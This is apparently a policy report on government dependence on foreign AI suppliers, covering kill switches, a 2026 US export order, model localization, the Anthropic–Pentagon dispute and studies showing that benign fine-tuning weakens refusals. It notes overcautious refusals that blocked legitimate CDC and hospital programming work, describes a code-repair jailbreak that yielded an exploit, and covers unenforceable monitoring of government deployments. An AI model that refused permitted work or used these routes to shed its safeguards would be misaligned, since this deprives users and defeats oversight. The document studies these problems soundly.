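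Member states would decide which services need more than level 1, and health care is among the sectors they would have to assess. Few services may end up at the higher levels. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that only about 10 percent of cloud contracts would carry a strong sovereignty standard. *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Irion and Warso, 2026) concludes that the act is more likely to preserve the status quo than to help build a European alternative. Some non-European companies object that the act discriminates against them.

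The detailed criteria could also prevent a supplier from cutting off an abusive customer, a problem that neither side of that dispute has emphasized. At level 2, the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) require measures to prevent a foreign company or government from disrupting the service, and controls that block remote features in foreign software which could "materially tamper with or disrupt" it. The text makes no exception for a supplier responding to a customer's abuse. Read literally, it would require a provider to disable an American developer's remote off-switch whether the developer meant to use it against a hospital or against a police unit tracking protesters. The European operator could still suspend the customer, so the power to stop abuse would remain in the EU, but with the operator rather than the developer.

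These rules also would not test how a model behaves, so a cloud could meet level 4 while hosting an assistant that gives a nurse the wrong dose. The Commission leaves health, safety and fundamental rights to the EU's AI Act, which does not cover sovereignty.

### The court, the Israeli unit and Project Nimbus

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, over the court's arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. American companies generally may not provide services to a person under such sanctions. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

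Microsoft disputed part of this, and its president, Brad Smith, said the company had never stopped serving the court as an institution. The company acknowledged that Khan had lost access to its services, and said it had been in contact with the court throughout. The disagreement is largely about who disconnected him and who made that decision. The difference may not matter much to a European official, because in both versions the head of an international prosecution lost his email because of an American sanction. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package.

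Smith had already tried to calm such fears in April 2025, when he promised that Microsoft would challenge in court any order to suspend its European cloud. He also promised that it would keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if Microsoft lost. These promises cover orders against cloud operations in Europe, so it is unclear whether they would have helped a single sanctioned prosecutor.

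In August Microsoft came under pressure to cut off Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency. The Guardian, with the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, had reported that month that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, largely in the Netherlands. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September Smith announced that the company had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry because a review had found evidence supporting parts of the report.

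This is the clearest example of a supplier enforcing a safety norm against a government after delivery. Microsoft stopped particular services for one unit and continued the rest of its work in Israel. It acted only after journalists had identified what to investigate, and it said it had relied on its own business records without reading the customer's content. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, well before Microsoft acted. In a disconnected installation, Microsoft would have had neither the records nor the means to disable the services.

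A buyer can try to remove this power by contract. In October 2025 the same three publications reported on leaked documents about Project Nimbus, the $1.2 billion deal under which Google and Amazon have provided cloud services to the Israeli government since 2021. According to these reports, the terms bar both companies from suspending the service or restricting how Israel uses it, even when a use breaches their ordinary policies. The reports also describe coded payments that the companies would use to alert Israel if a foreign court secretly made them hand over its data.

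Google and Amazon both denied evading their legal obligations, and Israel's finance ministry denied making companies break the law. These denials mainly concern the alleged payments. Google had said earlier that Nimbus customers must follow its terms of service and usage policy, which is hard to reconcile with the reported ban on suspending service. Outsiders cannot resolve this without seeing the contract. But if the reports are right, Israel secured from Google and Amazon the protection that would have stopped Microsoft from acting against Unit 8200.

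### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable has strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos has fewer and went only to selected partners who use it to defend software against hackers. Three days after the release, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from both, and Americans lost access too because Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time. Kahn (2026) reported the same night that the department had used national security export controls, and a US official confirmed the department's letter to reporters for Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

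The stated reason was national security, and the letter gave no details. Anthropic understood the concern to be a jailbreak, which it described as asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that Amazon researchers had found the technique. Fable had identified several software vulnerabilities for the researchers and had written code showing how to exploit one.

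Anthropic argued that this was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. In its own tests, less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tried, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit. If those tests are right, the order denied foreigners something they could get elsewhere. But this account comes from the company under the order, and the government has published no evidence of its own. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent and fair process set out in law.

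On 26 June the US government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos again (Fortune, 2026), and four days later it lifted the controls. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes the Commerce secretary's letter, which Reuters had seen. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the limits if circumstances change or the company breaks its commitments.

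Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. When the filter blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers it. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. So within three weeks, one government's objection had changed how a commercial model behaved for customers in every country, and foreign buyers had no part in the decision. A hospital programmer in Portugal who now gets more refusals while repairing an appointment system has no Portuguese authority to appeal to.

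In the settlement, Anthropic also promised to notify American officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and to let them test new safeguards. Other governments do not get this information, though a foreign health ministry running its clinics on the same model would find the warnings at least as useful. Bove (2026) reports that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce secretary, described the two weeks of work as ensuring the model's "alignment" with US interests, which may differ from a foreign buyer's.

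### How allies reacted

British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable. Nolan quotes several continental politicians who drew the same conclusion, including former French prime minister Édouard Philippe, who compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls infrastructure can unplug it. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* described the order as the moment the "kill switch" stopped being hypothetical. DW reports that more than 170 technology executives signed an open letter warning that the order deprived defenders of their best tools.

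Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, disagrees with the "kill switch" reading. He allows that the order may have been misguided or disproportionate, but argues that it was not a deliberate move against Europe or any other ally. He is probably right about the motive, because the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, which suggests that it was not aimed at Europe. The motive helps in estimating how often this will happen again, but it matters less to a clinic that has to get through the next two weeks.

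A sovereign cloud would not have helped much. When the controls ended, Anthropic had to restore Fable separately on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so customers who reached the model through those companies had lost it too. European administrators and encryption keys held in Europe protect the machines and the data, but they don't give a ministry any right to a model that an American developer can withdraw.

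Buyers objected to the supplier's power but mostly kept dealing with those who hold it. The EU negotiated over access with the White House rather than Anthropic, according to The Next Web (2026). Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a repost of an Axios report, notes that the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains, even while Washington was restricting their access to frontier models. A Commission spokesman wanted more talks about getting Mythos but insisted that European legislation was "not up for negotiation". Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, asked that trusted partners be included in the process so that they could apply similar standards instead of having them imposed. His complaint is more useful because he accepts that somebody should control dangerous models and asks for a say in how.

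### Contract terms that could separate abuse from politics

No contract can exempt an American company from a lawful US order, but a health ministry could negotiate terms that would still let the supplier stop abuse and would reduce the damage if the US government intervenes.

The ministry could begin by agreeing to a short, closed list of abuses that justify suspension, such as using patients' conversations for surveillance. The supplier would have to put its evidence in writing and suspend only the unit and service involved, as Microsoft did in Israel. An arbitrator acceptable to both sides would review the decision within days. If the supplier stopped the service for any other reason, it would owe compensation and help moving to another provider.

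The supplier could promise to notify the ministry of a government order the same day unless the law forbids it, to state the order's legal basis, and to contest the order where it has grounds. Microsoft's promise for Europe is a model for the commitment to contest orders. That commitment would not have kept Fable running in June, because an order that takes effect immediately leaves no time for a lawsuit.

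Continuity therefore depends more on preparation. The Commission's draft criteria would require a documented plan for moving away from foreign software if another country imposes restrictions. For an AI assistant, that plan should name a replacement model already tested in the national language, because a substitute may respond very differently to a suicidal patient. In June, Anthropic's other models stayed available, so a ministry that had tested one of them could have switched the same evening. A broader order would have covered those models too, which is a reason to keep a second replacement from another country or with open weights. Sellers have a similar problem. 凤凰网科技's *美国AI战略的悖论* (2026) ("The paradox of America's AI strategy") relays a lobbyist's advice that companies joining the American exports programme prepare to lose one layer of their stack suddenly.

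A more ambitious term would split control of the off-switch. The supplier could install a sealed copy of the model in the buyer's country that nobody could disable without approval from both the supplier and an independent body the two sides chose together. A supplier that cannot shut a model down alone cannot obey an order to do so. AWS already makes a similar argument about data, saying that it can respond to legal requests only where it has the technical ability. Under this arrangement, though, the supplier also couldn't act alone in an emergency, and the exporter's government might refuse to license it or might forbid all further updates. Splitting control would make more sense for a clinic assistant than for a model as good at hacking as Mythos.

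The two governments could do more than the companies. American nuclear agreements state in advance what entitles the United States to demand its material back. An AI agreement could list the grounds for withdrawing a model and set a minimum notice period outside emergencies. Each government would then know which threats the other takes seriously, and a sudden order to withdraw a model on other grounds would at least be a visible breach.

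All these terms depend on the buyer being willing to let someone else stop its abuses. A health ministry probably is, since it has little interest in spying on patients. The same country's interior ministry might insist on something closer to the reported Nimbus terms, and it usually has more influence over what the government signs.

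## What suppliers let governments and armed forces change

A government that buys an AI model can usually change the model's language, tone and some of what it will discuss. Suppliers are less willing to change their limits on weapons and surveillance, though they loosen them for selected agencies. Anthropic gave up most of its limits for the Pentagon in 2025 and 2026 but refused to drop the last two. Two American courts have since disagreed about whether the Pentagon could blacklist the company in response.

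### OpenAI's rules for local versions

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions to a model by authority, and each level overrides the ones below it:

1. Root rules are fixed, and even OpenAI's own messages to the model cannot override them. Most are prohibitions, for instance on contributing to catastrophic risks.
2. System rules come only from OpenAI, which can vary them by product or by the user's age.
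3. Developer instructions come from the customer who builds an application on the model.
4. User instructions come from the person typing.
5. Guidelines are defaults that the context alone can override.

A health ministry that builds its clinic assistant on an OpenAI model counts as a developer. It can't change the top two levels, but it has wide freedom below them, for example over how the assistant answers a fifteen-year-old who asks about contraception. Patients typically don't see a developer's instructions, so they wouldn't know what the ministry had changed.

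OpenAI's promises are stricter for consumer products such as ChatGPT, where localization should not override anything above the guideline level "except as it relates to legal compliance". That exception could be large, because a government that wants a local version can also write the law. The main protection left is OpenAI's promise to give notice of omissions. OpenAI encourages but does not require developers and the administrators of organizations' accounts to follow the same principles.

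| | ChatGPT for consumers | A government's own application |
|---|---|---|
| Language and tone | Can change | Can change |
| Content that local law forbids | OpenAI leaves it out | The government can leave it out |
| Balance of facts | Localization may not change it | The consumer promise does not apply |
| Notice of what is missing | Promised in each affected answer | Encouraged |
| Red lines, such as weapons of mass destruction and mass surveillance | Fixed | Fixed |

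### The version for the Emirati government

OpenAI published its approach to localization on 6 February 2026. The same day, Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that the company was working with G42 on a model tuned for the UAE, which would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

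This last claim comes from a single unnamed source and describes what the buyer hoped for, which may differ from what OpenAI agreed to build. OpenAI officials did tell Albergotti that the version was for the Emirati government's use. The public would keep the global ChatGPT, with notices where Emirati law prohibits an answer. In its own post, OpenAI names only the Estonian pilot and says it is exploring others.

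A political line would seem to conflict with OpenAI's promise about the balance of facts, but that promise probably does not cover a version for civil servants. OpenAI could apparently supply a government with a model that favours the monarchy, without telling the people who use it, and still keep every promise it has made about ChatGPT. Its red lines against manipulation and against eroding participation in civic life would still apply, and would matter much more if ministries used the model to answer citizens.

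That is a real possibility, because OpenAI offers to provide "customized ChatGPT to citizens" of partner countries for health care, education and public services. The consumer promises may not apply if a ministry or a company like G42 runs such a service instead of OpenAI, and a patient using it could hardly tell the difference. OpenAI could remove much of the doubt by publishing how the Emirati version differs from the standard one.

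OpenAI also has commercial reasons to be accommodating. MGX, an Emirati investment fund that G42 backs, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025, and Albergotti reports that Abu Dhabi might be crucial to the company's effort to raise another $50 billion. A buyer that is also an investor has more influence than a health ministry with a small contract, though this doesn't show that OpenAI gave way on anything.

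### Exceptions for government customers

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows the company to tailor terms to the mission and legal powers of "certain governmental customers" if it judges the remaining protections adequate. The clause does not limit such terms to American agencies. Customers without such a contract may not use Claude to design weapons, manage a battlefield, recognize faces for surveillance, or identify content for a government to censor.

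The policy also has a rule on medical advice that a health ministry could easily overlook. If Claude recommends a treatment or dose for a particular person, someone qualified must review the recommendation before that person gets it, and the patient must be told that AI helped produce it. A clinic assistant that told patients directly how to adjust their medication would break this rule, but one that only explained how a drug works in general would not. None of the published American export terms protects patients this specifically.

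Anthropic's exceptions for the US government have grown over time. *Expanding access to Claude for government* announced contractual exceptions in 2024 that let selected agencies analyse foreign intelligence, for instance to combat human trafficking or identify covert influence campaigns. In 2025 the company also changed the model itself, and according to its *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, the resulting models "refuse less when engaging with classified information". By January 2026, the policy for Pentagon work also permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection.

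Reducing refusals on classified material is a fairly clear case of localization. Caution about secret documents makes sense in a commercial model because the user may have stolen them. An analyst with a security clearance is allowed to read them, so the government's clearance rules replace the model's caution. Allowing offensive hacking is a more serious change because it loosens a limit that protects people outside the contract. This is also localization, since the agency's legal authority replaces that limit, but the people whose networks the agency attacks have no say in the change.

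Anthropic also gave up much of its ability to see what its government customers do. The best public account of this is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Commercial Claude's safeguards detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov's monitor gives each prompt a risk score but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The usage policy for this work is "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing. The monitoring has been localized if the Pentagon checks the scores itself, but stripped if nobody checks them, even though the software is still running.

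Google, Microsoft and Mistral leave governments similar freedom in different ways. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. Its policy on prohibited uses of generative AI has allowed exceptions where benefits to the public substantially outweigh the harms, and Google cannot see the traffic of customers who run Gemini on its disconnected cloud. In 2024 Microsoft put GPT-4 on a cloud with no internet connection for American intelligence agencies. On its ordinary cloud, approved customers can apply to turn off the logging and human review that Microsoft uses to detect abuse. Mistral has released many models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which does not restrict what people use them for, so an army can download and use one without negotiating a usage policy.

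These companies also word their limits on surveillance differently. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* contrasted Anthropic's broad limits with OpenAI's ban on the "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which may permit monitoring that a government has authorized. OpenAI's later red line against mass surveillance is not restricted to unauthorized monitoring, but it does not define how many people a government must watch before the surveillance counts as mass.

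### The two limits the Pentagon rejected

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon involves a domestic customer rather than an export, but it produced hundreds of pages of emails, memos and sworn statements. Negotiations between suppliers and foreign governments rarely leave such a public record.

Anthropic and the Pentagon had worked together for more than a year. Anthropic won an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and the Pentagon's security agency had given it a top-secret clearance while its usage limits were in force. That autumn the Pentagon wanted Claude on a new platform, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to replace all its usage restrictions with "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

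Anthropic had different reasons for the two bans. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. That reason could stop applying as models improve. On surveillance, it argued that AI enables practices that existing law was not written to address, and a better model would make that problem worse.

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, ordered that all its contracts for AI services include the "any lawful use" clause. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency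 to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

The Pentagon argued that a supplier's influence over its own model is a security risk. Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic, wrote that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He accused the company of seeking an "operational veto". He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line.

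The claim about interference during an operation did not hold up in the lawsuit. Anthropic provided unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. To update the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The government then argued that a future version might be poisoned before delivery, but conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

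The Pentagon's argument is stronger if it rests on unpredictability rather than sabotage. Commanders have to know what a system will do, and training can make a model refuse an order in a situation that nobody tested. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, similarly argues that a supplier of critical AI creates "operational uncertainty" when it keeps control over lawful military uses. This is a reasonable worry about any trained model, but a weak reason to single out Anthropic, which had announced its two limits openly and offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

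### Why the courts disagreed

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on almost everything. On 25 September, a D.C. Circuit appeals panel voted two to one to uphold a separate exclusion of the company in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

The courts applied different laws. Lin applied one on the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system. She held that it targets hacks and other covert acts, so it does not cover a company that openly insists on its contract terms. The appeals court applied a law that covers "any person" who might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its use. Judge Gregory Katsas found ample support for the exclusion under this wording. He pointed out that Anthropic admits to building restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what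 government users asked.

The rulings also conflict in ways that the differences between the laws do not explain. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it, while Katsas concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term. His colleague Neomi Rao had called the model "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, while Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented, called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

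One refusal that the government cited repeatedly in California involved civilian public health work. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. Anthropic and its partners worked with the government to adapt the model's use to the agency's mission and expertise. Protections designed for the general public can also obstruct legitimate experts at a foreign health ministry, which might wait much longer for an exception.

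Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would agree to rehear it, given that it had reversed rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018.

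### When the buyer's law replaces the supplier's limit

The phrase "all lawful uses" replaces a supplier's norm with the buyer's law, so in principle it is localization. How much protection is left depends on what that law covers. The Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. This is looser than Anthropic's ban, but officials have to apply it. If Anthropic is right that surveillance law has gaps, the change is stripping within those gaps, because nothing replaces Anthropic's limit there.

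The clause is less worrying for the most severe hazards. Anthropic's blocks on making biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons are built into the model and were separate from the two contract terms in dispute. American law and international treaties also ban biological and chemical weapons, so a clause that permits only lawful uses should still exclude them. Protections for people against their own government are more fragile, because that government can often change the law.

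| Change | Type of norm | What replaces it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT leaves out what local law forbids | Content | Local law, with a notice | Localization |
| An Emirati model follows the monarchy's line, if the report is right | Values and content | The buyer's preferences | Localization, possibly without a notice |
| Claude Gov refuses less over classified material | Content | Security clearance rules | Localization |
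| The Pentagon may use Claude for offensive hacking | Severe hazard | The agency's legal authority | Localization |
| Anthropic cannot see or act on Claude Gov's risk scores | Monitoring | The government's own checks, if it makes any | Stripping, if it makes none |
| The Pentagon demands "all lawful uses" | Weapons and surveillance | American law and Pentagon rules | Localization, with stripping where the law has gaps |

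### What this means for allied forces

An allied army might buy the same model as the Pentagon but be in a much weaker position, because it would depend on a foreign company. The order of June 2026 showed that the company's government can withdraw a model overnight. If the Pentagon considers an American supplier's influence a security risk, an allied defence ministry has more reason to consider it one.

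Anthropic's limit on surveillance would also need rewriting for an ally, because the Pentagon version protects only Americans and not the ally's own citizens. The ally could instead accept Anthropic's standard policy, but that policy is much stricter than the terms the Pentagon rejected and bans battlefield management. A defence ministry that wants Claude for military operations therefore has to negotiate its own exceptions, and under the published policy Anthropic decides whether to grant them.

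The American blacklisting may affect allies through their contractors. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, attorneys advise companies that work for the Pentagon to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A European arms maker that supplies both the Pentagon and its own country's army might find it simplest to remove Claude from all its work, and its government would then lose the product because of a dispute it had no part in.

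NATO already uses American military AI. In March 2025 it bought a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System for its operational headquarters. The system combines intelligence and battlefield data, and uses language models among other kinds of AI. The published rules on responsible use are six principles that NATO, the buyer, adopted in 2021. They cover lawfulness, accountability, traceability, reliability, bias, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Unlike Anthropic's two limits, they do not ban particular uses. The contract is not public, so a supplier's usage policy may apply as well.

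Britain has more detailed rules of its own. A 2024 Ministry of Defence directive sets requirements for the AI that British forces use, including systems they buy, and makes named senior officers responsible for it. British policy also requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The ministry signed a £400 million cloud contract with Google in September 2025. If an American supplier dropped its limit on autonomous weapons, British policy would still require human involvement.

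Those rules apply to how British forces use a model, but they don't determine how the supplier trains it. The Pentagon is a far larger customer than any ally, and it now wants suppliers to put no limits on its models beyond those set by law. If suppliers build one military model to those terms and sell it to allies too, those allies will get the Pentagon's preferences as well. An ally that wants the model to refuse more requests would have to add those refusals itself or pay for a separate version.

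## Whether a model's safety training survives local adaptation

When a government retrains a model to suit its own needs, the model can stop refusing requests the government still wants it to refuse, even if the new training data contain nothing harmful. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, some retrained models kept all their refusals, while others answered more than half of the harmful requests. The result depended on the data, the language and the model, and partly on chance.

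### How harmless training weakens refusals

Suppose the health ministry holds an open-weight model and wants it to answer like a nurse from its own country. It collects a few thousand questions and good answers in the national language and fine-tunes the model on them. The training software adjusts the weights again and again so that the model becomes more likely to produce those answers. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) writes the quantity that this process minimizes as

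L(θ) = −E[log π_θ(y | x)]

Here θ stands for the weights, x for a question, y for the answer in the data, π_θ(y | x) for the probability that the model gives that answer, and E for the average over the dataset. The formula has no term for refusals, so when the data include no harmful requests, a change that improves the nurse's answers scores well even if it also makes the model explain how to poison someone.

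Many buyers would use a cheaper method called LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The added weights still alter the computation that produces a refusal. When the ministry runs the model itself, it does so without the supplier's filters, so the trained refusals may be the only protection left.

In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. They suggested, without testing it, that the model might be forgetting the difference between harmful and harmless requests. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to distinguish harmful from harmless requests using a model's internal activity, then applied the same probes, unchanged,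 to 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models.

At the last word of the request, the probes worked as well as before in every version, including those that complied with most harmful requests. But at the last position before the answer begins, the gap between harmful and harmless requests shrank to a median of 38 percent of its original size in versions whose refusals had weakened, compared with 87 percent in the other versions.

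One test request asked how to rob a bank. On a scale where 0 is a typical harmless request and 1 is a typical harmful one, the request scored 1.02 in the original Llama-3.1-8B just before the model answered, and the model refused. After fine-tuning on a general set of instructions, the score was 0.52 and the model began to list steps. After fine-tuning on school mathematics instead, the score was 1.01 and the model still refused.

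So the information that a request is harmful seems to survive, while its connection to the refusal weakens. *When Safety Routing Breaks* reaches a similar conclusion with a different method, and argues that this explains why refusals are so fragile yet recoverable. Cao and colleagues do not claim that the shift they measured causes the weaker refusals. Their probes also did less well on requests from unfamiliar sources. On those requests, the versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 84 percent of the original separation even at the last word.

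A monitor that reads the request should keep working after harmless fine-tuning if the supplier calibrated it on the original model. The supplier could ship such a monitor with the weights, which would be useful for a ministry that runs its own model.

### Which harmless data do the damage

Cao and colleagues trained each model on 1,600 examples from one of five English datasets, and repeated each run three times with different random seeds. They then gave every version 288 harmful requests, and another AI model judged whether the answers complied. For five of the models, the table shows the percentage of these requests they complied with. Alpaca contains general instructions with helpful answers, GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and MedQA contains medical exam questions.

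| Model | Before | After Alpaca | After GSM8K | After MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7 | 34.4–59.0 | 0.3 | 1.0–1.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1 | 24.7–26.4 | 2.8–3.5 | 1.4–3.8 |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3 | 63.5–67.7 | 21.9–25.0 | 22.6–28.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3 | 18.1–23.6 | 4.5–5.9 | 1.7–4.2 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0 | 19.4–29.2 | 24.3–35.8 | 0.3 |

Training on medical exam questions hardly weakened the safety of any of the models, as the MedQA column shows. But a health ministry building an assistant to talk to patients would probably train it on open questions with helpful written answers, because the assistant needs practice in conversation. Such data are more like Alpaca than MedQA, so the MedQA results are less reassuring for the ministry than they look.

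Fine-tuning on mathematics isn't reliably safe either. Cao and colleagues found that training on the GSM8K math dataset did not make Llama-3.1-8B less safe but made OLMo-2-13B comply with at least 24 percent of harmful requests. *RefusalGuard* (2026), however, reports a substantial loss of safety in Llama-3.1-8B after fine-tuning on the same dataset. Differences in training and testing procedures may explain the disagreement, but a ministry could not have predicted from the dataset's name which result it would get.

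Two runs with the same model and dataset could also differ by as much as 26 percentage points because of the random seed alone. A supplier's test of one fine-tuned copy is therefore weak evidence about the copy a ministry makes from the same model and dataset.

Training all the weights did more damage than LoRA. In the two models that Cao and colleagues trained this way, compliance with harmful requests was between 41 and 84 percent. Qwen3-32B, the largest model they tested, was damaged less than most, and its compliance rose from 2.1 percent to between 13 and 22 percent on the instruction datasets. Keeping a pilot small offers little protection, because much of the damage comes early. In the LoRA runs that ended with weakened refusals, compliance rose by a median of 9 points after 200 examples and 22 points by the end.

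A national model may be adapted several times, first to the language, then to medicine, then to the forms that one hospital uses. *SafeAnchor* (2026) argues that the erosion of safety training compounds over these rounds, and that earlier defences dealt with only one round at a time.

All this concerns buyers who mean well. Anyone who holds open weights can also remove a model's refusals deliberately.

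### What the percentages mean for a clinic service

Suppose the clinic assistant receives 2,000 harmful requests a year and has no filter. The expected number of harmful answers is the number of requests multiplied by the share with which the model complies. Using the rates that Cao and colleagues measured for Llama-3.1-8B:

- original model: 2,000 × 0.007 = 14
- after MedQA, worst run: 2,000 × 0.014 = 28
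- after Alpaca, best run: 2,000 × 0.344 = 688
- after Alpaca, worst run: 2,000 × 0.590 = 1,180

If the ministry then built a filter that caught nine out of ten harmful answers, 118 a year would still get through from the worst Alpaca run, about eight times as many as the original model would produce with no filter.

The 0.7 percent rate comes from two answers out of 288, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 2.5 percent, or from 2 to 50 failures a year. The doubling from 14 to 28 failures could easily be noise, but the rise after Alpaca is much too large to be explained that way.

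The calculation also assumes that a clinic receives the same kinds of requests the researchers used, which came from collections about crimes and weapons. It doesn't cover a patient who types that she wants to die. She needs a careful answer, but a model that refused to talk to her would count as safe on this measure.

### Training a model in a new language

Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) report the largest experiment on language in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*. They generated 1,000 harmless questions and answers in English, translated them into eight other languages, and fine-tuned small open models from three families on each version. They evaluated 357 models on 440 harmful prompts, which native speakers checked and corrected in every language. The resulting compliance rates aren't comparable with those of Cao and colleagues, who used different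 prompts.

| Model | Tuned in | English test, before and after | Test in the tuning language, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | Portuguese | 30.2% → 72.0% | 17.7% → 60.3% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Hindi | 30.2% → 76.8% | 16.6% → 42.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Portuguese | 34.5% → 49.5% | 13.2% → 25.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | 34.5% → 50.5% | 23.0% → 13.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2% → 72.5% | 65.7% → 43.0% |
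| Qwen3-0.6B | Hindi | 83.2% → 36.5% | 42.3% → 4.8% |

Fine-tuning Gemma-3-1B on the English version of the same data raised its compliance in English to 65.5 percent, so most of the damage in the English test came from fine-tuning itself rather than from the use of Portuguese. Part of the rise in compliance in Portuguese may have come from the model learning to write better Portuguese, but that can't explain all of it, because the model's willingness to answer harmless requests hardly changed.

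The slightly larger Gemma-3-4B better illustrates the risk to a ministry. After training in Portuguese, it complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese prompts as before. In English, the Gemma-3-4B models trained in other languages generally became more cautious. A supplier that tested the adapted model only in English could conclude that it had become safer.

The Qwen model had the opposite problem. It refused more after training, but it also answered fewer harmless requests, which suggests the training had damaged it generally. A nurse who asked such a model about an overdose might get no help. Standard ability tests don't distinguish between these problems, because Hawkins and colleagues found no consistent relation between changes in ability and changes in safety.

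The main experiment used models with at most 4 billion parameters and a fairly strong training setting. With a gentler setting, Gemma-3-1B's compliance in Portuguese still rose from 17.7 to 42.5 percent. In a smaller trial with models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, trained in English and Hindi, results again varied by model family. Llama-3.1-8B complied more in English, while the Qwen models complied less.

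*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, cites a 2025 study by Upadhayay and Behzadan that found the same kind of loss when they taught aligned models new or invented languages with harmless data. The review applies this finding particularly to African-language models, whose developers often start from a foreign model and add languages to it.

### Safety differs between languages before anyone adapts the model

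Some of the gap exists before any local adaptation. Government safety institutes and similar offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results without identifying which belong to which model.

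Human reviewers found an average of 85.1 percent of answers acceptable for one model and 73.7 percent for the other. Rates were slightly lower in most languages than in English, but all were within about 10 to 15 points of the English rate. Protection against jailbreaks was weakest. The last column of the table shows how often an AI judge and the human reviewers disagreed about an answer.

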